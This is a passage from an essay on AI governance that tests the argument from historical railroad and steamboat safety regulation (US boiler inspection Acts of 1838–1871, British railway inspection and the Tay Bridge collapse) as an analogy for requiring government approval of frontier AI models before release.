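# Railroad safety rules and internet-era deregulation as analogies for governing AI

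## The argument from railroads and the internet, and how to test it

Governments are deciding how to regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of the dispute is about prior approval, which would bar developers from releasing a model until an authority has examined and passed it. There is little direct evidence on how such a rule would work for AI, so both sides argue from older technologies. One common story is that governments checked railroads and other large technologies for safety before the public used them. Another is that the United States left the internet almost unregulated, and harm followed.

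Governments are already making this choice. In May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), more than 60 allies of President Trump asked for AI models to be tested and approved before release, and Trump then put off signing an order that would have increased oversight. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for what AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls "the most powerful AI models".

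Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, so the set changes whenever better ones appear. To make one, a developer trains a model on a very large body of data, adjusts its behaviour with further training, and tests it for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. This testing is called pre-deployment evaluation. The developer then usually releases the model through an app, or through an interface that lets other companies' software use it, and can still change or withdraw it later. Some developers instead publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and after that nobody can recall it. A developer's staff may also use a model well before the public can. It is therefore harder to say what counts as "before deployment" for an AI model than for a railway line, which has an opening day.

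A government can also test an AI model without having the power to approve or stop it. Britain has an institute that tests models before and after release, but a speaker in a January debate complained that the government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models and then stalled (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

### The five steps

Advocates of prior approval tend to state parts of the historical argument and leave the rest implied. The full chain below is a reconstruction:

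1. Governments reviewed large infrastructure technologies, such as railroads, for safety before deployment.
2. Governments did not review the internet and its platforms in this way.
3. Harm followed because of that.
4. Frontier AI resembles both in the ways that matter.
5. So governments should review frontier AI before deployment.

Steps 1 and 5 are easy to find in recent debate, though usually with drugs or aircraft in place of railroads. Max Tegmark is an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. In late 2025 he debated the policy analyst Dean Ball on Shapira's podcast (*Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*) and argued that anyone who sells medicines, cars or airplanes must first satisfy independent scientists that the product is safe enough. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, had used the same three examples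 two years earlier in *Six months later, our call to slow AI development is more crucial*, published in The Hill. In early 2026 Tegmark urged a Canadian parliamentary committee to "treat AI like any other industry", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

Other people have argued for steps 2 to 4. In testimony to a US Senate committee in March 2026, Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked whether Congress would "repeat the mistakes of Section 230" with AI (*Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, 2026). Section 230 is the 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. A former Twitter and Meta official similarly argued in Fortune (2025) that by the time governments tried to regulate the platforms it was "too late", because people depended on them too much, and that AI is going the same way.

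J.B. Branch, of the consumer group Public Citizen, mentioned railroads and the internet together in congressional testimony in December 2025, but used railroads differently from the five steps. In *From Principles to Policy*, Branch (2025) drew one lesson from technologies "from railroads to pharmaceuticals to social media", that "the absence of early guardrails" multiplies harm. Railroads are therefore Branch's example of what goes wrong without early rules. If that is right, step 1's claim about railroads is false. The conclusion might still hold, since railroads would become a second case of harm that early rules could have prevented, but the argument would lose its example of early review working.

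The rival argument uses the same history to conclude that America should let AI spread and write rules for the harms that actually appear. According to this argument, America let steamboats and railroads spread first, regulated their harms once experience had proven them, and gained more than a cautious country would have.

Frazier (2026), in *America's Forgotten Secret to Innovation*, makes this case at length for the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, and sums up the American habit as "try first and regulate later". Frazier acknowledges the harm this habit caused, putting deaths in steamboat accidents at about 2,400 by 1838, the year of the first substantial federal safety law, and calling many of the later deaths preventable. Frazier still supports some rules, and wants governments to build the expertise to measure harm and to write laws with expiry dates so that legislators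 have to review them.

The two sides may partly be describing different periods. The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, an essay that favours both technology and safety work, describes a history in which "technology came first and safety came later". The first cars had no seat belts, and companies sold drugs without testing them. Demand for precautions grew mainly in the twentieth century, after people had died. On this account, Tegmark's list fairly describes how governments treat some industries now, but not necessarily how they treated those industries when they were new, as AI is. It doesn't follow that governments should wait again. The essay's view is that learning from disasters worked, but had the great fault that people had to die first.

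### Six tools that "regulation" can mean

Both stories use vague terms. "Reviewed for safety" could mean that an official had the power to keep a railway closed, or only that somebody looked at it once a year. "Unregulated" could refer to different gaps in the law. Carson's complaint about the internet is that Section 230 took away injured people's power to sue. The remedies in the testimony, none of which is prior approval, follow from that complaint: liability standards that an agency can revise, a market for independent audits, and compulsory insurance. The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) also says that America regulated the early internet too lightly, but its example is a 1998 moratorium on certain internet taxes.

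This leaves a gap between steps 3 and 5. Suppose that social media did harm people because the law shielded the platforms from lawsuits. The natural remedy would be to let people sue AI companies. Requiring a government examiner to approve each model before release would need a further argument. The analogy therefore depends on which rule was present or missing in each case. Six tools cover most of the history, and a restaurant can illustrate all of them.

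| Tool | What the law does | Around a restaurant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior approval | Forbids opening, sale or use until an authority has examined and passed the thing | A health inspector must pass the kitchen before the first customer eats |
| Equipment mandate | Requires a named safety device or design | The kitchen must have a fire extinguisher |
| Periodic inspection | Sends an examiner back at set intervals | The inspector returns every year |
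| Incident reporting | Obliges the operator to tell an authority about accidents or dangerous failures | The owner must tell the health department when several diners fall ill |
| Liability | Lets injured people claim compensation in court | A diner with food poisoning sues the owner |
| Immunity from liability | Blocks such claims against a protected party | A diner posts a false review, and the owner cannot sue the website that carries it |

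Prior approval comes in stronger and weaker forms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the strong form to new medicines. Carpenter (2024) defines this form as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on their results. Aircraft rules work somewhat differently. Ball pointed out in the debate with Tegmark that the aviation regulator asks manufacturers for positive statements about parts, such as that the turbine blades have a certain chemistry and meet a certain technical standard, rather than for proof that a plane will never crash.

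Liability applies after an injury, although the prospect of a lawsuit can make a company careful beforehand. Opponents of prior approval fall back on liability more than any other tool, but it works poorly for very large harms. Ball, who opposes a ban on superintelligence, conceded that if someone used a model to start a pandemic that caused a hundred trillion dollars in damage, a court could bankrupt the developer and still not compensate the victims in full. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore weakest for the disasters that worry Tegmark most.

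A light-touch policy leaves an industry mainly to markets, self-regulation and general law, including liability. Immunity goes further by exempting one kind of business from part of that general law. Deregulation means repealing rules that already exist, as Congress did for railroads in 1980. In the 1990s, Congress mostly declined to make new rules for online services, though people often describe American internet policy of that period as deregulation.

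### Four questions for each case

Four questions can test any of these histories, whichever side brings it up:

1. Did it happen as told?
2. Did the rule, or its absence, cause the result?
3. What conditions made it work?
4. Does AI meet those conditions?

Quite a few claims misdescribe the regulation they cite. Tegmark lists cars among the products that need approval, but in the United States carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no safety agency approves a new model before it goes on sale. Other sides of the debate make similar mistakes. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* argues that governments should regulate the effects of AI, not the technology itself, on the ground that America never regulated "the railroad tracks and switches", only effects such as rates and worker safety. But in 1893 Congress regulated the machinery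 itself to protect workers, requiring particular couplers and brakes on trains.

It is harder to establish why deaths rose or fell than to establish that they did. If deaths fell after a safety law, the law may have caused the drop, or engineers may have been building better machines anyway. If harm followed a decision not to regulate, critics of that decision have to show that a rule available at the time would have prevented it. Frazier argues against critics of the steamboat era that stricter inspection might have raised fares and sent some travellers back to horses, which also killed people, so whether a tougher law would have led to a better outcome is "unknowable". That seems too strong, since historians can sometimes compare places or periods that had different rules. But the difficulty is real, and it also applies to the paper's own conclusion that more cautious policies would not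 have matched the gains from trying first, because that conclusion also depends on what would have happened under different policies.

An analogy can hold up under both of these questions and still fail. Suppose a town requires a load test before any footbridge opens, in which workers pile on sandbags to twice the weight of the largest likely crowd. In thirty years no tested bridge collapses, while several untested bridges of the same design collapse in the next town. Then a guard dog mauls someone, and a councillor proposes that an examiner spend an hour with each guard dog before its sale, because "testing before use worked for bridges".

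The councillor is right that the load test prevented collapses. It worked because a bridge behaves much the same under sandbags as under people, and because it will be nearly the same bridge next month. A dog that is calm with an examiner may bite a child a year later in another owner's yard, so the success of the bridge test doesn't support a one-hour test for dogs. Other rules for dogs might still work well, such as a muzzle requirement (an equipment mandate), owner liability or a much longer test.

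With AI, much of the argument is over the conditions. Carpenter lists several reasons why the FDA's approval model, simply applied, fits frontier AI badly, including that it is hard to say what the regulated product is and deeply uncertain what harms to look for. Ball opened the debate with a similar objection, that a law against superintelligence would have to define it and would probably ban useful systems as well. Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. It could name the harms that society will not accept and require each company to persuade independent experts that its product won't cause them. Ball then objected that general-purpose systems affect almost everything, so a regulator enforcing such a law would probably end up with very broad powers, which established industries could use to hold back technological change.

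Tegmark's proposal also depends on someone being able to produce the evidence. At the Canadian hearing, whose transcript is openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, the machine-learning professor David Krueger testified that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Tegmark, a witness at the same session, wanted the law to stop companies from releasing products unless they could prove that these would not make biological weapons for terrorists, and added that nobody currently knows how to give such guarantees. If both are right, a strict approval rule would keep the most powerful models off the market until the science improved, while a lenient rule would let models through on tests that cannot establish safety. Tegmark and Aguirre accept the delay, at least for superintelligence (AI far more capable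 than people at nearly everything). Their institute wants governments to prohibit it until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. If approval is to work for AI roughly as it does for medicines, with good products regularly getting through, it will need better tests than Krueger thinks exist.

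## Steamboat boilers in the United States: inspection laws of 1838, 1852 and 1871

Steamboats were the first technology subject to a federal safety law in the United States, so they are a natural first test of step 1, the claim that safety review came before deployment. Robert Fulton's steamboat made its trip up the Hudson in 1807. Congress first required boiler inspections in 1838, rewrote the system in 1852 because it had failed, and put it under a single national head in 1871.

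### Why boilers burst

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the boilers typical of steamboats on the western rivers (the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries). Each was a cylinder of riveted quarter-inch wrought iron plates, some 32 feet long and 42 inches across, and a boat might carry seven of them. Steam pressure tends to split such a cylinder along its length, and the stress on the metal equals the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness. At a steam pressure of 110 pounds per square inch, the stress is 110 × 21 ÷ 0.25, or about 9,200 pounds per square inch. Good iron could bear several times that, but corroded, badly made or overheated iron might not. When the shell tore, the pressure dropped and much of the very hot water turned to steam at once, so the boiler exploded instead of leaking.

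Low water was a common cause of overheating. On early boats the pump that fed the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fire going at the dock because building up steam again wasted time. The water level then fell, and the fire heated and weakened the metal that the water no longer covered. Most explosions happened at or near docks.

People at the time knew that explosions were associated with low water in the boiler, but not why. Some thought the water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. Others thought that water pumped into very hot steam flashed into vapour at enormous pressure. Many blamed high-pressure engines, although low-pressure boilers had injured more people before 1832. Critics also blamed captains who raced, and engineers who had served apprenticeships as short as three months.

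Each theory implied a different law. After the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour in 1824 and killed 13 people, a House bill called for an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers. The bill died soon after leaving committee.

### The toll before federal law

Frazier counts 42 boiler explosions and about 273 deaths between 1825 and 1830, or 6.5 deaths per explosion. Boston Review gives the same number of deaths. Frazier calls the period five years, but counting both end years gives six, for an average of seven explosions and about 45 deaths a year.

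Annual deaths varied widely around the average. Multiplying the death rates of Langlois and colleagues by their traffic estimates gives 4 deaths on the western rivers in 1827 and about 115 in 1830, when the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed some 60 people. The historian Louis Hunter estimated about 3,270 deaths nationwide from 1816 to 1848, or roughly 100 a year.

States acted before Congress. Alabama required inspections in 1826. Louisiana later added stricter tests and barred owners without a current inspection from claiming insurance. Four more states passed similar laws. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, these laws were "virtually ineffective" because each applied only to travel within one state.

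### The 1838 Act

In April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. Ten weeks later Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* on steam vessels. It worked as follows:

1. The boat's owner or master applied to the federal district judge, who appointed one or more "skilled and competent" inspectors with no stake in making boilers or engines.
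2. An inspector examined the boilers every six months and the hull every year, and certified whether in his opinion they were sound.
3. The owner paid each inspector five dollars per inspection.
4. The owner gave one copy of the boiler certificate to the customs collector, who issued the boat's licence, and posted another on board.

Owners who ran a boat without a licence faced a $500 penalty. Courts sometimes enforced this. Betts, a federal district judge, imposed the penalty on the *Daniel Jackson* for running a ferry service without inspection and licence. On paper, the United States had a form of prior approval combined with periodic inspection, though boats already in service could continue operating until the law took effect that October.

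But the law gave the inspector no definite criteria for judging a boiler. It required only "a thorough examination" and an opinion, with no pressure test, no maximum working pressure and no standard for the iron. Congress was fairly precise about lifeboats, requiring two or three on lake and sea vessels, each big enough for at least twenty people. Owners had to hire "experienced and skilful" engineers, but nobody examined or licensed them. Crews had to open the safety valve when the boat stopped, which relieved the pressure but did not keep the water level up.

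The 1838 Act paid inspectors in a way that discouraged strict inspections. An inspector earned five dollars whether he passed or failed a boat, but failing boats could reduce his future income. Fees were his only pay, and owners chose when to call him and, where the judge had appointed several inspectors, which one to call. An inspector with a reputation for failing boats could therefore expect fewer calls. A careful examination also took longer than a cursory one and paid the same. Nobody supervised the inspectors, and the Act set no penalty for a false certificate.

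Langlois and colleagues describe the resulting inspections as often perfunctory and sometimes fraudulent. They add that even a thorough visual inspection was essentially useless without a pressure test, so honest inspectors would have missed many weak boilers too. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note that draws lessons for AI from these Acts, also points to a shortage of candidates. Judges knew little about boilers, and the people who did tended to work in the trade, which disqualified them.

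Congress also tried to deter carelessness through the courts. A crew member whose negligence killed someone could get up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter. In a lawsuit, an explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

### The Franklin Institute's experiments

Much better information on boilers already existed. After the *Helen McGregor* disaster, the House told the Treasury to investigate explosions, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to run experiments. Historians consider this the first federal research grant. From 1831 to 1836, a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tested boilers and blew some up in a quarry outside the city.

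The team showed that water did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler, and that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure. When they injected water into a boiler full of very hot steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further the more water they added. The flashing theory predicted the opposite. They also reported on the weaknesses of the usual water gauges, on the quality of wrought iron, and on fusible alloys, which melt when a boiler overheats and let the steam escape.

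The 1838 Act required boiler inspections, and Langlois and colleagues say that this research influenced Congress, although the Act did not include its technical content, such as rules on gauges, alloys and iron. Frazier's claims that the research did not reach Congress, and that Congress therefore tried to govern engineers instead of boilers, are not quite right.

There are several likely reasons. Nine days before the Act, Congress had passed another law to have people test inventions for preventing explosions, so it still regarded the technical question as open. Many Democrats preferred penalties after an accident to administrative oversight before one. The *Moselle* disaster also pushed the House to act quickly. Few people on the rivers knew of the findings, because only 500 copies of the Institute's report were printed outside its own journal. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published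 long extracts in a report printed in 10,000 copies, and the next Act covered many of the same subjects.

### What changed in 1852 and 1871

Congress passed its second steamboat Act on 30 August 1852, about a month after fire destroyed the *Henry Clay* on the Hudson. (*Boiler Wrecks* calls the fire an explosion.) In 1871 Congress expanded the inspection system with *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life on board* steam vessels.

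| | 1838 | 1852 | 1871 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boiler check | Examination and opinion every six months | Pressure test before first use and every year | Pressure test, plus sealed instruments that record excess pressure |
| Inspector's pay | Five dollars per inspection, from the owner | Government salary | Government salary |
| Licensed crew | None | Engineers and pilots | Captains and chief mates too |
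| Supervision | None | Nine supervising inspectors | A national head, and board rules with the force of law |
| Main coverage | Steam vessels generally | Passenger steamers, but not ferries or tugs | Ferries, tugs and freight boats too |

To pressure-test a boiler, inspectors filled it with water and raised the pressure, to one and a half times the working pressure for high-pressure boilers. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or crack without exploding. The 1852 Act capped the working pressure of a new 42-inch boiler with quarter-inch plates at 110 pounds per square inch and rated other high-pressure boilers by comparison. It also required enough feed water "whether such vessel is in motion or not", which addressed the danger at the dock.

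Owners still helped to fund inspection, but they now paid the customs collector $20 to $35 a year, depending on the size of the boat, and the Treasury paid inspectors fixed salaries. An inspector who took any other payment lost his post and could go to prison for up to six months. Inspectors' income therefore no longer depended on pleasing owners. The Act also required engineers and pilots to report serious accidents to inspectors or lose their licences.

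The Treasury introduced the Evans patent safety guard after 1852, and *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) treats it as a failure.

The remaining weaknesses became clear in April 1865, when the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,400 people on board, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prisons. Probably more than 1,700 died. *Boiler Wrecks* blames lax and corrupt enforcement more than weak rules. The 1871 Act added a supervising inspector-general to make enforcement uniform, required the certificate of every passenger steamer except ferries to state a passenger limit, and made inspectors guilty of manslaughter if their fraud or misconduct caused a death.

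The Steamboat Inspection Service began in 1852, though the 2026 papers disagree about the date. Frazier dates its launch to 1838 but then calls the 1852 body the first federal agency to monitor a private industry. *Boiler Wrecks* credits the 1871 Act with establishing it, but that Act kept ten existing supervising inspectors in office. Langlois and colleagues date it to 1852, and *Not Originally Intended*, a Claremont Review of Books review of a history of American administration, also has it in place by the 1850s.

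### How far the laws reduced deaths

The best figures cover boiler explosions on the western rivers. The totals below are Langlois and colleagues' yearly rates multiplied by their estimates of the miles passengers and crew travelled.

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per year | Deaths per million person-miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1825–1838 | about 90 | about 940 | 67 | 0.27 |
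| 1839–1852 | 151 | 1,557 | 111 | 0.09 |
| 1853–1860 | 47 | 578 | 72 | 0.03 |

Other death totals are harder to use. Frazier's figures of about 2,400 deaths by 1838 and 3,500 by 1852 leave only 1,100 for the years between, fewer than occurred on the western rivers alone. This may be because the first figure covers all steamboat accidents and the second only explosions. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts more than 700 deaths from seven explosions in the eight months before that Act, while the western rivers had 238 deaths in all of 1852.

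Deaths per mile fell by about two thirds after the 1838 Act, but travel was already getting safer as builders and crews gained experience. When Langlois and colleagues allowed for that trend, they found no measurable effect from the Act. Deaths per year still rose, because traffic grew faster than safety improved.

The 1852 Act had a measurable effect. Explosions fell from 16 in 1852 to 5 in 1853, when the new inspections began. Langlois and colleagues' projection of the earlier pattern implies about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, but 47 occurred, 64 per cent fewer. The gap narrowed: projected explosions were more than four times the actual number in 1853, but less than twice the actual number in 1860.

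Better equipment may explain some of that fall. In the years just before 1852, many boats adopted glass water gauges, wrought iron boiler ends and a separate pump that kept working at the dock. But these changes were gradual, and the drop in 1853 was sudden. Deaths per mile had also been slightly higher in 1849–1852 than in 1839–1842, because the average explosion killed more people. So the law probably caused most of the fall after 1852. The figures can't show which part of the law mattered most, because Congress introduced pressure tests, salaried inspectors and licensed engineers together.

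Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than regulation did. That is possible, but their statistical tests cover only the laws. Their series also stops in 1860, so it excludes both the 1871 Act and the *Sultana* explosion, which killed about three times as many people as all the western river explosions of 1853 to 1860 combined.

The 1852 result is also relevant to Frazier's view that nobody can know whether a stricter early law would have worked better. A British parliamentary committee had recommended in 1817 that steamboat boilers be inspected and tested, so the idea was available to Congress in 1838. A cut of 64 per cent from 1839 onwards would have saved about 1,000 of the 1,557 people who died by 1852. The true number would probably have been lower, because the better pumps and gauges weren't yet common, but a stricter law seems likely to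 have saved some lives.

Step 1 is therefore historically false for steamboats. Americans travelled on them for 31 years before any federal inspection, and for 45 years before federal law required a boiler test. By the time Congress required inspectors to pass each new passenger-boat boiler before use, explosions had killed more than 3,000 people and experiments had shown much of what to check. Requiring approval also wasn't enough. The 1838 Act already required a licence and an inspector's certificate, but it failed because the inspector had no real test to apply and depended on the owners for his income.

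## British railways: government inspection before a line could open

From 1842 the British government could keep a new passenger railway closed for as long as its inspectors thought the line dangerous. British railways therefore fit step 1 better than American steamboats, which ran for decades before any federal inspection. But the government gained this power 12 years after the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened, and lost it over each new line once that line began to carry passengers.

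### The first lines

Parliament passed a separate Act for each early railway, mainly so that the company could buy land from unwilling owners. Some of these Acts included safety rules, but no official inspected the finished line.

The Liverpool and Manchester company tested locomotives itself. In October 1829 it held a competition at Rainhill, near Liverpool, to find out whether locomotives could work the line better than fixed engines pulling trains by cable. Ten locomotives entered, and five competed on a mile of level track. The rules let the company test each boiler with water at 150 pounds per square inch, three times the highest steam pressure it allowed. Only *Rocket*, built by George and Robert Stephenson, completed the trials, and the Stephensons won the contract to supply the line's locomotives.

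The Rainhill trials mostly tested whether a locomotive could do the work, not how to run trains safely around people. When the line opened on 15 September 1830, the trains stopped partway for water, and some guests climbed down onto the tracks although the company had asked them not to. *Rocket* came along the other track and struck William Huskisson, a Liverpool MP and former cabinet minister, who died that evening.

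### Notice in 1840, a power to postpone in 1842

The *Railway Regulation Act 1840* required companies to give the Board of Trade, the government's commerce department, a month's notice before opening a line, or pay £20 for each day they ran without it. The Act also let the Board appoint inspectors and reject companies' byelaws. But the Board could not stop a line from opening, so if an inspector found a half-finished bridge, the Board could only advise the company to wait.

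The Board recruited its inspectors from the Royal Engineers, the army's engineering corps, and chose which officer to send. Railway companies therefore couldn't pick a lenient inspector, as American steamboat owners sometimes could under the 1838 Act.

The *Railway Regulation Act 1842* added the missing power. It worked as follows:

1. The company gave a month's notice that it intended to open a line to passengers.
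2. It gave at least ten days' notice of when the line would be complete and ready for inspection.
3. If the inspector thought that opening the line would endanger the passengers, he reported his reasons to the Board. The Act accepted two kinds of reason: incomplete works or track, and insufficient arrangements for working the line.
4. The Board could then order the company to postpone the opening for up to a month, and had to send it a copy of the report.
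5. If a further inspection also went badly, the Board could postpone the opening again, as many times as necessary.

A company could legally open its line once the notices had expired, unless the Board had ordered it to wait. This made the Act slightly weaker than the rules for new medicines, which require prior approval. Unlike the 1840 Act, it did not cover lines that carried only goods.

Parliament used the same Act to correct two earlier safety rules. Some railways' own Acts had required level-crossing gates to stay shut across the railway, and others had limited loaded wagons to four tons. By 1842 experience had shown that gates were safer shut across the road, and that heavier wagons were often safer too. This supports one of Frazier's arguments for waiting, that people who write rules early know too little. But Parliament fixed both mistakes fairly quickly, so early rules need not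 be permanent.

The 1842 Act also required companies to tell the Board within 48 hours about any accident that seriously injured a passenger. The Board could demand details of other serious accidents, including those that hurt nobody. Courts could not use these reports as evidence, so companies had less reason to hide near-disasters from the Board.

### One inspection, from notice to decision

In 1858 the Belfast and County Down Railway was completing a single-track line of about 12 miles between Comber and Ballynahinch, in the north of Ireland. It sent its notices on 18 June. Eight days later, Captain Tyler told the Board that opening the line would be dangerous (*Reports of Inspections of New Lines of Railway*). The rails were not fully fastened, rock in the cuttings was too close to the sides of passing carriages, and some signals, fences and crossing gates were missing. The company's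 engineer had also found the line less ready than he expected, and the company had withdrawn its ten-day notice.

Tyler also wanted a written assurance about how the company would prevent collisions on a single track. The chairman and secretary certified that the company would never have more than one engine in steam on the line at a time, unless two were pulling the same train.

A second inspector, Lieutenant-Colonel William Yolland, visited on 15 July. The company had still not done much of what Tyler had asked for, and Yolland found further faults. Signalmen could not see some of the signals they operated, and the company needed to rehang others so that they would show danger if a wire broke. The Board postponed the opening by a month. A third inspector, Captain Ross, found the signals still incomplete in August, and the Board postponed it by another month.

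The company had meanwhile admitted confusing two roads near Saintfield. It had built a bridge where Parliament had allowed a level crossing, and a level crossing at a road where the Board's officer had advised against one. The company's engineer estimated that a bridge under the railway would cost about £1,600. On 30 August Ross reported that the rest of the line was safe. On 8 September, 82 days after the first notices, the Board wrote that it did "not object to the opening", provided the company used only one engine at a time and built a bridge at the unauthorised crossing as soon as possible.

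These inspectors found visible faults that could have killed people, and the company fixed them before carrying passengers. The Board also used its power over the line's opening to get a promise about daily operation that would have been hard to get later.

The fine for disobeying the Board was fairly small, at £20 a day. Captain Galton's *Report to the Lords of the Committee of Privy Council for Trade* gives average receipts for Irish railways in 1858 that come to about £34 a day for a line of this length. A company could perhaps have paid the fine and opened anyway, but it would have found it very hard to defend itself in court after an accident on a line that the Board had officially called dangerous.

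The Board often postponed openings. Galton lists 39 lines or parts of lines whose opening it postponed, in a year when 426 miles of railway opened. More than a dozen of them had opened by the end of the year, so postponement often meant a delay of weeks or months. Galton doesn't count the lines that passed first time, so his figures don't show the refusal rate.

It is also hard to say how many lives the inspections saved. Twenty-six passengers died from causes beyond their control in 1858, in about 139 million journeys. But the law applied to all new passenger lines, so there are no uninspected British lines from the same years for comparison.

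The network grew quickly under inspection, from 2,036 miles at the end of 1843 to 9,506 at the end of 1858. It might have grown faster without inspection, but this is evidence that requiring approval before opening need not cripple a young industry.

### The Tay Bridge

Inspectors had trouble with new designs and with bad weather long before the Tay Bridge collapsed. In June 1846 the inspector-general, Charles Pasley, approved the North British Railway's line from Edinburgh to Berwick. Heavy rain that September damaged its bridges and earthworks and put 19 miles of track out of use.

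Three years later another inspector, Lintorn Simmons, refused to pass a viaduct at Torksey in Lincolnshire because its tubular girders were a novel design. Leading engineers objected, and the viaduct's supporters threatened to call for a parliamentary inquiry. The Board then approved the viaduct without changes. From then on it held that inspectors should check designs against rules the profession already accepted, not make up new ones. This protected good new designs from nervous inspectors, but it also meant that inspectors would probably miss any hazard the profession underestimated.

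The engineering profession underestimated wind. Thomas Bouch designed the Tay Bridge for the North British Railway to carry a single track nearly two miles across the river to Dundee. In October 1869 he asked Yolland whether to allow for wind on open lattice girders with spans of up to 200 feet. Yolland replied that the Board did not take wind into account for such spans, according to *Court of Inquiry Findings* on Tom Martin's Tay Bridge Disaster Web Pages. Bouch later lengthened the main spans to as much as 245 feet, beyond the range the advice covered, and replaced the planned brick piers with iron ones.

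*Tom Martin's Tay Bridge Disaster Web Pages* reports that Bouch designed the bridge for a wind pressure of 10 pounds per square foot, a third of what he had used in 1866 for a proposed bridge over the Forth. The Open University's *Building the bridge* describes a warning during construction, when a gale blew girders off the piers and a worker died.

Major-General Hutchinson inspected the finished bridge for three days from 25 February 1878. He ran six goods locomotives, weighing 438 tons in total, across it at up to 40 miles an hour. According to the Open University, he watched for movement as they crossed through a theodolite, a surveying instrument that measures angles.

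The six locomotives tested the Tay Bridge's strength under a heavy train, whose weight presses down on the girders and columns. They put little load on the diagonal iron ties between the columns, which had to resist the wind pushing the girders and the train sideways. Hutchinson knew he had not tested for wind, and said he would like to see the effect of a high wind while a train was crossing, but he did not make this a condition of opening. He recommended a speed limit of 25 miles an hour.

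On the evening of 28 December 1879, about 19 months after the bridge opened, its 13 highest spans fell in a violent gale as a passenger train crossed them. Everyone on board died, with 59 known victims and estimates as high as 75. Martin and Shiels (2026) call the bridge's completion a national triumph and say that the collapse immediately raised concerns about other structures by the same engineer.

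The government appointed three commissioners to investigate: Henry Rothery, a lawyer and the Wreck Commissioner; William Barlow, president of the Institution of Civil Engineers; and Yolland, by then the chief inspector of railways. They wrote two reports. The Spectator's *The Tay Bridge Reports* explained at the time that they agreed on their conclusions but not on which facts they ought to report. Yolland and Barlow found that the cross-bracing and its fastenings had been too weak for the gale, and that earlier gales had already strained the bridge.

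Rothery agreed, but also assigned blame. In extracts that an MP read to the House of Commons, recorded in Hansard, he called the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained" and mainly blamed Bouch. The cast-iron lugs that held the ties could bear no more than a third of the load their size implied. Rothery thought a bridge properly built to the same plans might have withstood far more wind than blew that night. He also wrote that disregarding wind pressure could not be justified in future, but left open whether Hutchinson was to blame.

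Yolland was investigating a bridge on which he had given advice about wind. Robert Shiels argues in *A conflict of interest at the Tay Bridge Disaster Inquiry* (2024) that this made the inquiry procedurally unsound.

People still disagree about how much the gale contributed to the failure. The Open University's *Myths persist* calls it a myth that wind alone brought the bridge down, because the structure had deteriorated badly by then. Some engineers think swaying from passing trains had cracked the lugs, but others reject this. Hutchinson's test would have missed the problem in any of these cases, because workers had tightened the ties before he arrived and many came loose later.

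The bridge therefore passed a demanding test and then failed for reasons the test didn't cover. This can happen with any approval test, including a pre-deployment evaluation of an AI model. Sometimes regulators can improve the test once they know what it missed, but the British authorities took wind seriously only after people had died on the Tay. In 1881 a government commission recommended that engineers design railway structures for a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot. Parliament also had the Board inspect the new Forth Bridge at every stage of construction, according to the Open University.

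### Running trains, and the Armagh collision

The North British Railway did not enforce Hutchinson's speed limit, and trains often crossed parts of the bridge faster than 25 miles an hour. The Board could do little about this, because its powers over safety mostly ended when a line opened.

This was a deliberate policy. In 1858 a parliamentary committee on railway accidents concluded that companies should remain responsible for managing their lines, and that government interference was generally undesirable. Galton agreed. France regulated railway operation in detail, and Galton thought its rules showed that a government could hardly control some details without controlling the whole system. He also believed the companies' true interests were "nearly identical" with the public's. Tyler worried that orders from the Board would make it unclear that the companies were responsible for safety.

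The Board could investigate accidents and recommend changes, but companies were free to ignore its advice. In 1856 its inspectors looked into 71 accidents, according to the Board of Trade's *Report upon the Accidents which have occurred on Railways*. In 1867 a collision at Walton Junction killed eight people. Tyler had recommended improvements after a fatal collision there in 1862, and the company had not made them. Yolland complained that a small expense would have prevented the second collision, and that only the signalman faced prosecution.

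The company also had to pay the victims heavy compensation, so the threat of liability had not been enough to make it spend a small sum on safety. This counts against Galton's view that companies' interests matched the public's. A company may put off safety work even when preventing accidents would benefit it in the long run.

The *Regulation of Railways Act 1871* strengthened the inspectorate. It extended pre-opening inspection to new works on existing lines and allowed formal public inquiries with evidence on oath. But it also barred inspectors from exercising "any powers of interference" in a company's affairs.

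For years the inspectors urged companies to adopt three safety measures:

- Block signalling divides a line into sections and keeps a train out of each section until the one ahead has left it.
- Interlocking connects the levers for points and signals, so that a signalman cannot set them for conflicting movements.
- Continuous brakes act on every vehicle in a train and let the driver apply them all together.

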